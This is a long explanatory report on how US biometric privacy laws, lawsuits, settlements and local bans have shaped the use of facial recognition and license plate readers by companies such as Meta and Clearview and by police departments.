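Meta began a limited return to facial recognition in October 2024. It tested software that compared faces in suspicious advertisements with celebrities' profile photos, to catch scams that used their pictures. It also tested video selfies for account recovery. Meta said it would delete the facial data after each comparison. Reuters reported that a wider trial would leave out Illinois and Texas, along with Britain, the European Union and South Korea.

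These were mostly the narrow uses that Pesenti had described. Meta's exclusion of Illinois and Texas is better evidence of the laws' influence than the 2021 shutdown, because a leak or a change in national opinion would not have affected only those states. The Texas settlement, then only three months old, included a process for clearing new uses, but this was evidently not enough for Meta to include the state from the start.

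Meta's next project was much more ambitious. *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses to Millions of Phones* (Mehrotra and Cameron, WIRED, June 4, 2026) reported that Meta had put face recognition code into the companion app for its smart glasses. The system, called NameTag internally, would turn the faces of people in front of the glasses into faceprints and compare them with a gallery on the wearer's phone.

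Meta's smart glasses app had contained facial recognition code since January, and the system stored unrecognized faces on the phone, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app one day*. More than 50 million phones had the app. Meta had not switched the feature on, so the code is evidence of preparation, not public use. EFF's researchers confirmed WIRED's findings by examining the software.

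The next day, Meta released a version without the code. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code from its smart glasses* (2026) reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the feature purely exploratory and said the company had made no final decision. Meta denied that the report had affected the timing, which is hard to believe because the code had been there for months and disappeared within a day of the story. EFF noted that Meta would not tell WIRED whether it planned to bring NameTag back.

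Journalists and researchers, rather than a court, seem to have prompted the removal. The first known class action over NameTag came three months later. The threat of BIPA damages may have made Meta act faster, and may explain why it had not switched the feature on. But settlements totaling more than $2 billion had not deterred Meta from building the system and distributing it to millions of phones.

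The September lawsuit claims that Meta extracted biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photos to develop the glasses' recognition system, according to *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026). The plaintiffs are two parents, one from Illinois and one from California, and their children. According to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, they also accuse Meta of using such photos to train its generative AI models, and they seek the usual $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. Meta says the suit has no merit.

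Meta has asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a proposed class action that accuses it of harvesting Facebook and Instagram users' facial data to train AI models. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show that their particular photos were used, and that its financial services subsidiary exempts it from BIPA. If the second argument succeeds, other technology companies with payment businesses may be able to use it too. Courts have only recently begun to test the exemption. According to the law firm Dorsey, a court first examined it in a 2020 case, in which the judge declined to decide so early whether a fingerprint software company qualified.

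If Meta were sued over NameTag, it could also argue that it does not possess the data, because the gallery would be stored on the wearer's phone. Samsung won its case on that point. However, Meta had configured the gallery to receive updates from its own systems, so a plaintiff could argue that Meta controlled the data.

Consent would be a bigger difficulty, because buyers can agree to terms when they purchase the glasses but the people they look at cannot. Bystanders have already joined another suit, which accuses Meta of storing private videos from the glasses to train its AI models (Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*).

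Meta is also still trying to avoid Illinois law in disputes with its users. In a case about face data from Messenger, a federal judge ruled in February 2026 that Meta's choice of California law in its terms of service could not displace BIPA, because users would lose a "critical statutory privacy right" (MLex's *Meta loses US summary judgment ruling in Messenger and Messenger Kids case* (2026)). The judge later sent a question about the issue to the appeals court (Beecher Local's *Meta to ask appeals court to end biometrics suit over Messenger filters* (2026)). If Meta wins, companies may be able to avoid BIPA claims by their users by choosing another state's law in their terms of service.

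### Clearview loses its private customers

Clearview's original customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. After the New York Times exposed the business in January 2020, people in several states sued. That May, while opposing an injunction in one of the Illinois cases, Clearview told the court that it was canceling the accounts of all private customers and all customers in Illinois.

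Clearview's change is much stronger evidence that lawsuits affected what companies deployed than the Facebook shutdown is. Clearview announced the change in a court filing and used it to argue that the judge did not need to intervene. But Clearview could still have reversed the decision.

The ACLU and five other groups sued under BIPA later that month. They settled in 2022 through a consent order, a settlement that a court enters as an order so that it can punish a breach. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* contains these main terms:

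- **Private customers.** Clearview may not give private companies or individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, unless it complies with BIPA or one of the law's exemptions applies. This ban is permanent, but Clearview can ask the court to lift it if the law changes.
- **Illinois agencies.** Clearview may not serve state or local agencies in Illinois, including the police, for five years.
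- **Individual officials.** Clearview may not give access to government employees who are acting on their own account.
- **Illinois residents.** People can submit a photograph and ask Clearview to block results that show them. Clearview must also try to filter out photos taken or uploaded in Illinois for five years.

The ACLU obtained the bar on Illinois agencies by agreement. It probably could not have won the bar at trial, because BIPA exempts companies while they work for those agencies. The bar ends in May 2027.

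Police outside Illinois could keep using Clearview, and federal agents could keep using it even in Illinois. The agreement also required Clearview to delete its old faceprints but let it recreate them for government work. The plaintiffs acknowledged that Clearview would recreate them or already had. The deletion therefore did little to shrink the gallery that police could search.

Clearview's lawyer had some reason to say the settlement required no material change in the business, since the company had dropped its private customers two years earlier. But Clearview could have reversed that decision, and the order made it a duty that a judge can enforce. Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, reports that since the settlement at the latest, Clearview has served only government agencies and their contractors. Retailers lost access to a very large face database,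 while Clearview's police business grew.

### Why the class settlement left the business alone

A separate class action covered everyone in the United States whose biometric data was in Clearview's database. The first settlement talks failed because Clearview could not afford a large payment. If all of the roughly 12.5 million Illinois residents had won $1,000 each, the company would have owed $12.5 billion, about 55 times its value. Damages beyond what a company can pay do not add to the pressure on its owners.

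The lawyers eventually agreed to take a stake in the company instead. If Clearview sold itself or went public, the class would receive the value of 23% of its shares, subject to dilution by later investors. The stake was worth about $51.75 million in January 2024. Alternatively, a retired judge overseeing the settlement could sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval.

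Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. If every American were in the database and filed a claim, each person in Illinois would get about 72 cents of the $51.75 million and each person outside the four states about 7 cents, before legal fees. Most people never file, so actual payments would be larger, but probably still small.

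The settlement placed no new limits on Clearview. Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, two class members, objected that it tied people's compensation to the "continuation and expansion" of the invasion of privacy they had sued to stop. Several state attorneys general also opposed the deal, but the trial judge approved it in March 2025.

On July 13, 2026 the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval, but not because the deal lacked an injunction. Writing for the court, Hamilton gave several reasons why a fair settlement did not need one:

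- Only the Illinois members had BIPA claims, so BIPA could not support a nationwide injunction.
- The ACLU's order already restricted Clearview's private sales.
- The nationwide claim was for unjust enrichment, meaning that Clearview had profited unfairly from people's data. The objectors could not point to a biometric class action in which a court had granted an injunction on that basis.
- Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model voluntarily, and a trial might have used up its money before anyone received a payment.

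Hamilton added that the objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. He wrote that elected officials should decide how to weigh surveillance and racial bias against solved crimes and exonerated suspects. This seriously limits how well class actions can stand in for a general law. A judge reviewing a settlement decides whether it fairly compensates people for the claims they have, and most Americans had only weak claims against Clearview.

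The settlement failed because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get the least. Every representative who approved it lived in one of the four favored states, and so gained from a larger share for that state. Hamilton said that because the people due the least had no representative of their own, the court could not tell whether the ten-to-one ratio was fair.

He also saw a potential "red flag" in how the lawyers had obtained consent. None of the eight original representatives agreed to the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Some of the original representatives' lawyers had reportedly wanted an injunction instead of money, or had been willing to bankrupt Clearview by continuing to litigate. The case went back to the trial court, where the parties can negotiate again. A new deal would need someone to represent the rest of the country, but it could leave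 what Clearview sells unchanged.

### Features that stop at the state line

Companies also change products without being sued over them. Several have kept features out of Illinois:

- Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog there, because the dog recognizes its owners' faces.
- Google's Nest cameras offer alerts for familiar faces in other states but not in Illinois.
- In 2018 Google blocked people in Illinois and Texas from a feature that matched their selfies with portraits in museums.
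- Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, launched a feature in December 2025 that names familiar visitors, but left out Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon.

In May 2022 Meta turned off face filters and avatars on its apps in Illinois and Texas. Meta said the features did not use face recognition, but that it wanted to avoid meritless lawsuits under the two states' laws. It then began to restore them with a screen asking users to opt in.

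These examples support the claim that biometric laws affect what companies deploy, as well as the business groups' complaint that the laws deter harmless uses, such as filters that add dog ears to a face without identifying anyone. A doorbell that names visitors is harder to call harmless, because a delivery driver has not agreed to let it make a faceprint.

This evidence is biased because people notice when a company launches a feature everywhere except Illinois, but they rarely hear about a product that a company canceled, or redesigned for the whole country. The list also doesn't show how many companies ignore the law.

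### What Texas and Washington add

Several companies have treated Illinois and Texas alike, even though individuals can sue under Illinois's biometric privacy law but not under Texas's. This suggests that the right to sue isn't the only thing that matters. Google blocked its selfie feature in Texas four years before the state first used its law. The possibility of a $25,000 penalty seems to have been enough of a deterrent, at least for a large company with careful lawyers.

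Washington, by contrast, rarely appears on such lists. The state passed a biometric law in 2017 and left enforcement to its attorney general, who does not appear to have brought a major case under it. But the law is also narrower than the Texas one, because its definition of a biometric identifier excludes data generated from photographs and videos, which leaves out much of face recognition. Companies may ignore the law because nobody enforces it or because it doesn't cover them, and it isn't possible to tell which from this comparison. Since 2024, a separate health privacy law has also let people in Washington sue over some uses of biometric data, so the state no longer relies on public enforcement alone.

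Illinois lawsuits may have helped Texas enforce its own law sooner. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta a year after the $650 million settlement, over the same feature, when private lawyers had spent more than 30,000 hours on the Illinois case. Individuals' right to sue therefore probably matters most for getting a law first enforced. Once companies believe that someone will enforce it, a public official who can seek large penalties can have a similar effect.

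BIPA also has geographic limits. In October 2022, a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon in lawsuits over Diversity in Faces, IBM's collection of a million face images, which both companies said they had not used in their products. Illinois residents appeared in the data, but the judge ruled that BIPA did not apply because the companies had not obtained or handled the images primarily in Illinois. A company that scans customers in Illinois is thus much easier to sue under BIPA than a developer that downloads a training set in another state.

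### Rite Aid and Detroit

Two cases outside BIPA produced more specific rules than most of the large settlements. The first was against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC accused the company of using low-quality images, failing to test the software and ignoring the risk of errors. The software produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods.

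In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to an FTC order that banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them. The requirement to delete algorithms goes further than Clearview's settlement, because it prevents a company from keeping the product it built with the data. The FTC did not fine Rite Aid, which was already in bankruptcy.

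Again, the practice had ended before the order. Rite Aid switched off its cameras in 2020 while Reuters was investigating them, and said the decision was partly due to a wider industry debate in which large technology companies were rethinking face recognition. This is some evidence that the pauses by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft influenced a business that was not their customer. The FTC's order made it harder for Rite Aid to start again, but the chain closed its last stores in 2025, so the order now has little direct effect. It may still influence other retailers, because it showed that the FTC could use its general power over unfair business practices to act against careless face recognition.

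The second case followed Detroit's wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom police had linked to a theft of watches after a face recognition search. BIPA would not have helped him, since it is an Illinois law and exempts the police. Williams sued under the Constitution and Michigan's civil rights law, with the ACLU's help. Detroit settled in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and adopted new rules:

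- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result.
- They may not put a person in a photo lineup on the strength of a match alone. They first need independent evidence linking that person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color.
- The department must review cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

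The lineup rule addresses the risk that a witness will seem to confirm a match while only repeating the software's mistake. Software that searches for lookalikes will often find someone who resembles the thief, and a witness may then pick out that person because of the same resemblance.

Detroit police could still run facial recognition searches after the settlement, but it restricted what officers could do with the results and gave a federal court power to enforce the rules for four years. It is harder to know whether the settlement has prevented wrongful arrests, because Detroit had only a few known cases before it.

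### Which remedies changed products?

| Remedy | Money | Change in product or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's Illinois settlement | $650 million | Face recognition off by default; full shutdown later, for several possible reasons |
| Meta's Texas settlement | $1.4 billion | No clear change, since Meta had dropped the feature; a process for clearing future uses |
| Clearview's consent order with the ACLU | $250,000 in legal fees and costs, $50,000 for advertisements | Most private sales barred permanently; Illinois agencies barred for five years |
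| Clearview's class settlement, now vacated | Stake worth about $51.75 million | None |
| Threat of claims in Illinois and Texas | None | Features withheld, or offered with a consent screen |
| FTC order against Rite Aid | None | Five-year ban on a practice that had already ended |
| Detroit's settlement with Williams | $300,000 | New rules for arrests and lineups |

The size of a settlement is a poor guide to its effect on the defendant's conduct. Clearview's consent order and the Detroit settlement cost little, but both specified what the defendant could no longer do and left a court in charge of enforcing those limits. The Texas settlement cost thousands of times as much and mostly penalized conduct that Meta had already abandoned.

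The threat of damages changed products when a company expected to keep paying for as long as it kept scanning faces. Meta's filters and Ring's doorbells are examples, since withholding a feature in two states costs much less than a class action. The threat works less well on a company like Clearview, whose whole business depends on scanning faces and which cannot pay a large judgment. The court order against Clearview had more effect than the damages.

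## Did city and state bans hold?

The bans mostly kept police departments from owning face recognition software, and they probably prevented many searches. But officers in at least two cities got around them by asking other agencies to run searches, and neither city is known to have punished anyone. New Orleans and Virginia loosened their bans within two years.

The Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted bans on police use in 21 cities or counties in 11 states, plus the state of Vermont, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition* (2024). The bans differ in whom they cover and what officers may do with a match someone else found.

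### What San Francisco's ban covers

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance, which appears in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), made it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology. It does not define the four verbs, but in their ordinary meaning each one closes off a different route:

- **Obtain** covers buying the software, and also borrowing it or accepting a free trial.
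- **Retain** stops a department from keeping a system it had before the ban.
- **Access** stops an officer from logging in to a system that someone else owns, such as a neighboring county's mugshot database.
- **Use** covers running a search, whoever supplied the software.

The four verbs also apply to "any information obtained from" the technology. Without this second prohibition, an officer could have the next town run the search and send back a suspect's name. The supervisors exempted unrequested information that a department receives, as long as the department records this in its annual surveillance report.

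San Francisco's ordinance did not apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport and port, and the district attorney and sheriff could exempt a purchase by certifying that they needed it for an investigation or prosecution. It also did not restrict private businesses, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out at the time in *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny*.

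In another respect the ban was too broad, because it covered face verification as well as face identification. A city employee's phone could be illegal just for having face unlock. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11–0 to let departments keep devices with built-in face recognition if they could not delete the feature, did not use it and had not bought the device for it.

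The same amendment limited the ban to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". A lawyer could therefore argue that the ban does not cover the results of a search by police in Daly City, just south of San Francisco, because San Francisco did not issue their software. But the exception for unrequested information would then have little purpose, because results from outside agencies would be legal even if the city had requested them.

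San Francisco's police have not publicly relied on that argument. The San Francisco Police Department (2022) drafted a policy on footage from privately owned cameras, and the policy forbids officers to use data provided by facial recognition. The department also told the Washington Post that its officers' requests for outside searches had violated the ordinance.

### Other ways to write a limit

| Design | Example | Whom it binds | What it still permits |
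|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on city agencies | San Francisco, Boston | City departments, including the police | Use by businesses; results that another agency sends unasked |
| Ban on agencies and businesses | Portland, Oregon | City bureaus, and shops, hotels and other places open to the public | Use that another law requires |
| Conditions on each search | Massachusetts, Maine | Police throughout the state | Searches that meet the conditions |
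| Approval of each technology | San Diego | City departments | Anything the council approves |

Portland adopted the broadest ban in September 2020. Part of it applies to businesses open to the public (City of Portland, *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities*). Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000, and a business group sought exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021). The city agreed only to an exception for businesses and agencies that need the technology to comply with another law.

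People harmed by a violation of Portland's ban can sue for $1,000 a day, or for their actual losses if those are greater. This is the kind of private enforcement that makes BIPA effective. Ring chose not to offer its familiar-faces feature in Portland, which suggests that at least one large company took the ban seriously.

Massachusetts regulated facial recognition searches. Since 2021, police there have generally needed a court order to run one, and they must send the request to the state police, the FBI or the motor vehicle registry. A judge can issue the order if there are reasonable grounds to believe the result would be relevant to a criminal investigation, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a search warrant. Governor Charlie Baker had pushed for exceptions to the restrictions before he would sign the bill.

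Maine's 2021 law sets a higher standard but does not require a judge's approval. Police must have probable cause to believe the unidentified person in the picture committed a serious crime, and they must ask the state motor vehicle bureau or the FBI to run the search. A match alone cannot justify an arrest.

Under either state's law, police can still search for a suspect's face, but the search has to go through a small number of offices that can keep records. An outright ban offers more protection if officers obey it, but officers who break it have a reason to search informally, which may leave no official record.

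San Diego requires its council to approve each surveillance technology and to review its decisions every year. San Francisco's ordinance banning face recognition also set up a similar approval process for other surveillance tools. An approval process doesn't rule anything out in advance, and its strength depends on how skeptical the council is.

### Asking the neighbors

The San Francisco Police Department itself disclosed that its officers had requested outside face recognition searches. Its *SFPD Addendum to Annual Surveillance Report* (2023) describes four requests that two officers made while investigating three crimes. In the first case, a woman was robbed on May 13, 2020. A week later, an officer sent photographs of the incident to an analyst at a fusion center, an office where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence, and asked for a face recognition search.

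MacMillan's (2024) Washington Post investigation drew on this disclosure and counted at least five searches. Two officers had asked the fusion center to help identify suspects in a robbery, an aggravated assault and a stabbing. One of them had also asked the Daly City police about a stabbing. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* (2024) reports six searches. The totals may differ because an officer could ask more than one agency about the same case. None of the searches produced a match.

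Police in Austin, Texas, used outside searches more often and with more success. In June 2020, the city had banned the use of face recognition and "information obtained" from it, except in cases of imminent danger with the city manager's approval. But police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles north, had a contract with Clearview. MacMillan found that Austin officers received the results of at least 13 Leander searches after the ban.

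Emails show that Austin officers explicitly asked for at least six searches between May 2022 and January 2024. In at least seven other cases, Leander police sent results without a clear request. Most of the searches went through one Leander officer, David Wilson, who had become known within the Austin force. One detective wrote to him that the robbery unit had recommended him.

Some of the results helped the police. An Austin officer replied "That's him!" to one set of pictures, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Another search pointed to Tyrell Johnson as a suspect in an armed robbery. Prosecutors said he had the same hand tattoo as the robber and had worn the same clothes in a video on social media. Johnson said he was innocent and asked why the police did not have to follow the law when everyone else did.

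Clearview's rules did little to stop this. The company barred customers from sharing access with people outside their agency, and in 2023 it said it would restrict the feature for exporting results. Wilson appears to have pasted pictures into emails even after that announcement.

The known searches are a minimum. The San Francisco figures come from the police department's own disclosure, and the Austin figures come from public records requests and confidential sources. Police often leave face recognition out of their reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell a defendant about a search they treat as an investigative lead. A search in a city with a ban is even less likely to appear in an official file, because the officer would be documenting a violation.

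### Is it a violation to use another agency's match?

Officials have given conflicting answers about whether the bans held, partly because the bans' wording differs. The Markup reviewed 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get face recognition results from others.

Pittsburgh's ordinance does not affect databases and technology run by another government body. Councilman Ricky Burgess called the bill "window dressing" and voted for it under protest, pointing out that city police were already using the technology through the state of Pennsylvania. Ordinances in Boston, Alameda in California and Madison in Wisconsin have similar language. Madison police said they could also use results from businesses. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, thought they could accept results from other police agencies but not from businesses.

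Northampton, Massachusetts, had a ban with no such exception. Its police chief, Jody Kasper, said that her department could use matches from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, disagreed because the ban forbids the city to spend any resources on face recognition, including staff time. On his reading, an officer who follows up a match breaks the law even if the search cost the city nothing.

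San Francisco's distinction between requested and unrequested results is hard to apply. In 2020 the city's police sent other agencies a bulletin asking for help identifying a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion center, ran the man's photograph through face recognition software and sent back a name. Police said they had not asked for a face search and that officers had already recognized the man.

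The center's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the center runs a face search whenever it receives a request to identify someone. An officer who knows this can get a search without mentioning face recognition. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's district attorney at the time of the case, later said he had seen evidence that police commonly used such bulletins to get around the ban. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter, but a ban that depends on whether an officer "requested" a search gives officers an incentive not to ask for one explicitly.

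A stricter rule could ban police from acting on any face recognition match, no matter who sent it. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts supports restricting outside information but acknowledges that police can have trouble finding out where a tip came from. The rule would require officers to ignore even a match that named a possible murderer. Sena said his center would not "just sit on it" if it had such a lead.

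### Few consequences for breaking a ban

The San Francisco Police Department faced no consequences from the city for the outside searches. It said internal investigators had examined every incident, but would not say whether it had disciplined anyone. Austin's police department opened a review after the Post asked about the searches there.

Under San Francisco's ordinance, people can sue for a court order to correct a violation, and the city pays their legal fees if they win. Since the December 2019 amendment, they must first notify the city and give it 30 days to fix the problem. The ordinance does not provide for fines against departments or damages for people whose faces the police searched.

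That procedure works better for a missing policy than for an illegal search, because the city can still write an overdue policy but cannot undo a past search. If the city promises not to repeat the search, the person who was searched may have nothing left to ask a judge for.

Secure Justice, a nonprofit that monitors police surveillance, sued the city in July 2024. It accused the police of outsourcing face searches and of failing to submit 42 policies for other surveillance equipment. Its director, Brian Hofer, said the police had ignored every letter giving them a chance to correct violations.

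The city's own auditors later identified some of the same weaknesses. The City and County of San Francisco's *Surveillance Technology Report* (2025) found that nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance with the surveillance law, and that 31 older technologies still had no use policy.

San Francisco has since loosened its oversight of police surveillance. In March 2024, voters approved Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for a year before asking the Board of Supervisors to approve a policy for it. Under the current San Francisco Administrative Code, police can keep using the technology after that unless the board votes against it.

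The measure also allows the city to exempt police drones and public safety cameras from the surveillance chapter of its code. SFist, a local news site, concluded that police may now fly drones equipped with face recognition. This is uncertain, because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, which normally means the ban overrides the chapter's other provisions.

In September 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed limiting lawsuits under San Francisco's police surveillance ordinance, which he said encouraged "baseless but costly" claims. According to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF’s law that controls police surveillance* (2025), the proposal would leave enforcement solely to the district attorney, who works closely with the police, and the city attorney, who defends them in court.

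EFF urged the supervisors to reject the bill. It compared the hundreds of thousands of dollars that Dorsey complained about with the roughly $70 million the city spent settling police misconduct suits between 2010 and 2023. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill was still pending in July 2026, when supervisors were due to consider a separate proposal to audit surveillance technology every five years instead of every year.

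### New Orleans and Virginia change course

New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, as murders rose, the city council allowed police to use it to investigate violent crime. Officers had to send a picture of a particular suspect to trained examiners at a state fusion center, and the department had to report its searches to the council.

In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that Project NOLA, a private nonprofit, had been running live face recognition on more than 200 cameras around New Orleans. When a camera spotted someone on the group's watchlist, software sent an alert to police officers' phones. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests since early 2023, and the police had left most of these cases out of their reports to the city council. The police superintendent had paused the automatic alerts in April 2025 while the department checked whether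 they were legal.

The police did not have to buy anything to use Project NOLA's system, so a limit on purchasing would not have stopped them. The alerts also bypassed the examiners who were supposed to check a match before officers acted on it. New Orleans had allowed searches for suspects in past violent crimes, but its police used a system that scanned everyone who walked past a camera.

Virginia reversed its policy openly. A 2021 law barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless the legislature specifically authorized it, which it did in 2022. Police may now use it to search for suspects, victims and witnesses, among other purposes, but they may not track people in public in real time or use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant.

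The software must also score at least 98% for "true positives" in NIST's tests and perform similarly across demographic groups. The 98% requirement limits missed matches, but police who set a low threshold can still get many of the false matches that lead to wrongful arrests. The rule on probable cause is a better safeguard because it requires officers to find other evidence.

Campaigners had hoped that city bans would set an example for states and eventually Congress. But elected officials can also withdraw a ban once crime rises or police complain, as they did in Virginia and New Orleans. Both places still kept some restrictions, and Virginia's rules are stricter than those in states that never had a ban.

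### Why a city cannot stop immigration agents

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law, and courts don't let states or cities control how federal officers do their jobs. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a postal worker who had driven a mail truck without a state license. By the same reasoning, Portland's ban is unlikely to stop an immigration agent from using facial recognition on a phone.

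The cities that wrote the bans knew about this limit. San Francisco exempted federally regulated facilities at its airport, and Portland exempted Customs and Border Protection at its own airport.

The limit became much more important in 2025, when immigration officers began scanning faces on the street. In June, the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE was using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches for a match in a government gallery of about 200 million images. According to a Homeland Security document that 404 Media later obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

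Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026 over its immigration enforcement, alleging more than 100,000 scans. BIPA does not cover federal agencies, so the state had to rely on federal law and the Constitution.

Identifying faces with a phone also risks poor images and hurried decisions. 404 Media reported that in one case in Oregon, the app returned two different names for the same detained woman.

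In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order local officers to carry out a federal program. A city can therefore refuse to let its police run face searches for ICE, and a ban like San Francisco's would stop them from using a federal app. But stopping ICE's own officers from using facial recognition would take a federal court or an act of Congress, such as the bill Jayapal and Markey proposed in 2026.

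### Did the bans reduce searches or increase crime?

No published study seems to have compared the number of face searches in cities with and without bans, but a rough calculation suggests that the bans made a large difference. Clearview's figures imply about a million police searches in the 15 months to June 2024. San Francisco has about 0.25% of the US population, so at the average rate its police would have run roughly 2,400 searches in that period. The department disclosed about five outside searches in the first three and a half years of its ban. Even if the real number was a hundred times higher, it would be well below the average rate.

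This comparison is crude, because Clearview's figures are uncertain and San Francisco's police, who are wary of controversy, might have searched less than average even without a ban. But an officer who has to find a willing colleague in another town will probably run fewer searches than one with the software on a desktop computer.

The ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco* credits the city's ban with preventing face scans at the 2020 protests against police violence. Police watched those protests through hundreds of private cameras, which the ACLU considers a breach of the surveillance ordinance. The claim about face scans is plausible because police clearly wanted to monitor the crowds, but nobody can know whether they would have used face recognition without the ban.

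The best evidence on crime comes from cities that adopted facial recognition rather than cities that banned it. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), a study led by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson, covered 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It used a difference-in-differences design to compare cities that had adopted the technology with cities that had not yet done so. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, and the study found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crimes.

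If face recognition itself caused the fall in violence, bans may lead to more deaths. But the study assumes that violence would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups of cities. A police force that buys face recognition may also be hiring detectives or installing cameras, and the effects are hard to separate. The data end in 2020, when most bans were new or had not yet passed, so the study can't show what happened to crime after a ban.

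Police mostly cite individual cases to argue for face recognition. Baker, the Massachusetts governor, pointed to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 as the kind of event where investigators need it. Opponents of San Francisco's ban thought rules could make the technology safe. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Fortune (2019) that "good oversight and proper guidance" would ensure agencies used it appropriately.

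The Austin cases partly support this argument because the searches produced leads that police could check against other evidence. But the searches were done secretly in a neighboring town, without good oversight. The Austin officers had no training for them, nobody kept a central record, and defendants had little chance of learning how the police had found them. Even Clearview's Hoan Ton-That warned customers that sharing results with untrained people could lead to more mistakes. If a city thinks the leads are worth having, the Massachusetts model at least requires a judge's approval and a written request before a search.

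### What the license plate votes show

In 2026 several cities turned against another surveillance technology, automated license plate readers. These cameras record the plates of passing cars, and police can search the records to see where a car has been. Flock Safety, a major supplier, connects its customers' cameras in a network, so one department can search data from many others.

| City | Vote | What the city stopped |
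|---|---|---|
| Tempe, Arizona | 6–1, October | City agencies obtaining, using or querying plate readers |
| San Diego, California | Unanimous, November | Police use of Flock plate readers |
| New Bedford, Massachusetts | 8–3 to override the mayor's veto, November | City use of Flock plate readers |

Police misuse helped turn two of the councils against the cameras. In New Bedford, the police chief suspended the cameras in August after an officer was accused of using them to track her former partner (Barnes, 2026, *New Bedford City Council wants Flock cameras taken down*). The city gave notice in October that it was canceling its contract (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*).

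New Bedford's contract for Flock license plate cameras had expired by the time the city council overrode the mayor's veto and banned them, so the ban did not switch off any working cameras. It does make it harder for the city to bring them back. The mayor complained that the ban was "throwing the baby out with the bathwater", according to Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026).

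In San Diego, police had used plate readers in an internal investigation to follow an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The department said it had used the cameras in six misconduct investigations and that its rules allowed this. Three council members who had voted for the technology in 2025 changed their minds, giving opponents enough votes to override a veto, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), which reprints a report by NBC 7.

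San Diego's yearly review let the council act without drafting a new law. The council also voted 5–2 to stop using "smart streetlights" but renewed dozens of other police technologies. In the previous year's review, it had kept the plate readers running. Residents sued the city in 2024, alleging that it used surveillance technology at Comic-Con and other events without the usual approval, according to KPBS's *Lawsuit alleges San Diego's use of surveillance tech violates trust ordinance* (2024).

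Canceling a contract is easier to enforce than a rule about how police share data. California forbids its police to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. But San Francisco police found 299 illegal queries of the city's Flock network over a year, Mission Local (2026) reported, and this was at least the second such breach. Each query went to between 531 and 763 other agencies at the same time, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. A city in such a network has to trust hundreds of agencies to follow its rules, while a city without cameras has no plate records of its own for them to search.

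A city that gives up its own cameras may still want its neighbors' data, as Austin did. To prevent this, Fountain Hills, Arizona, also barred itself from buying plate data or search services, according to Focal News' *Fountain Hills Council Bans License Plate Readers Outright, Closing Data-Purchase Loopholes* (2026). Tempe's ban on querying other systems has a similar purpose, but its council added exceptions after some members worried about crimes that cross city boundaries. For example, Tempe can accept data from other cities in joint investigations if it did not ask for the data.

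This is close to San Francisco's exception for face recognition results, and Tempe may have the same trouble enforcing it. The local Libertarian Party chair asked for public reports on every use of the exceptions, according to The State Press' *Tempe passes Arizona's first ALPR ban, citing privacy concerns* (2026). Such reports would help only if officers recorded data they were not supposed to request.

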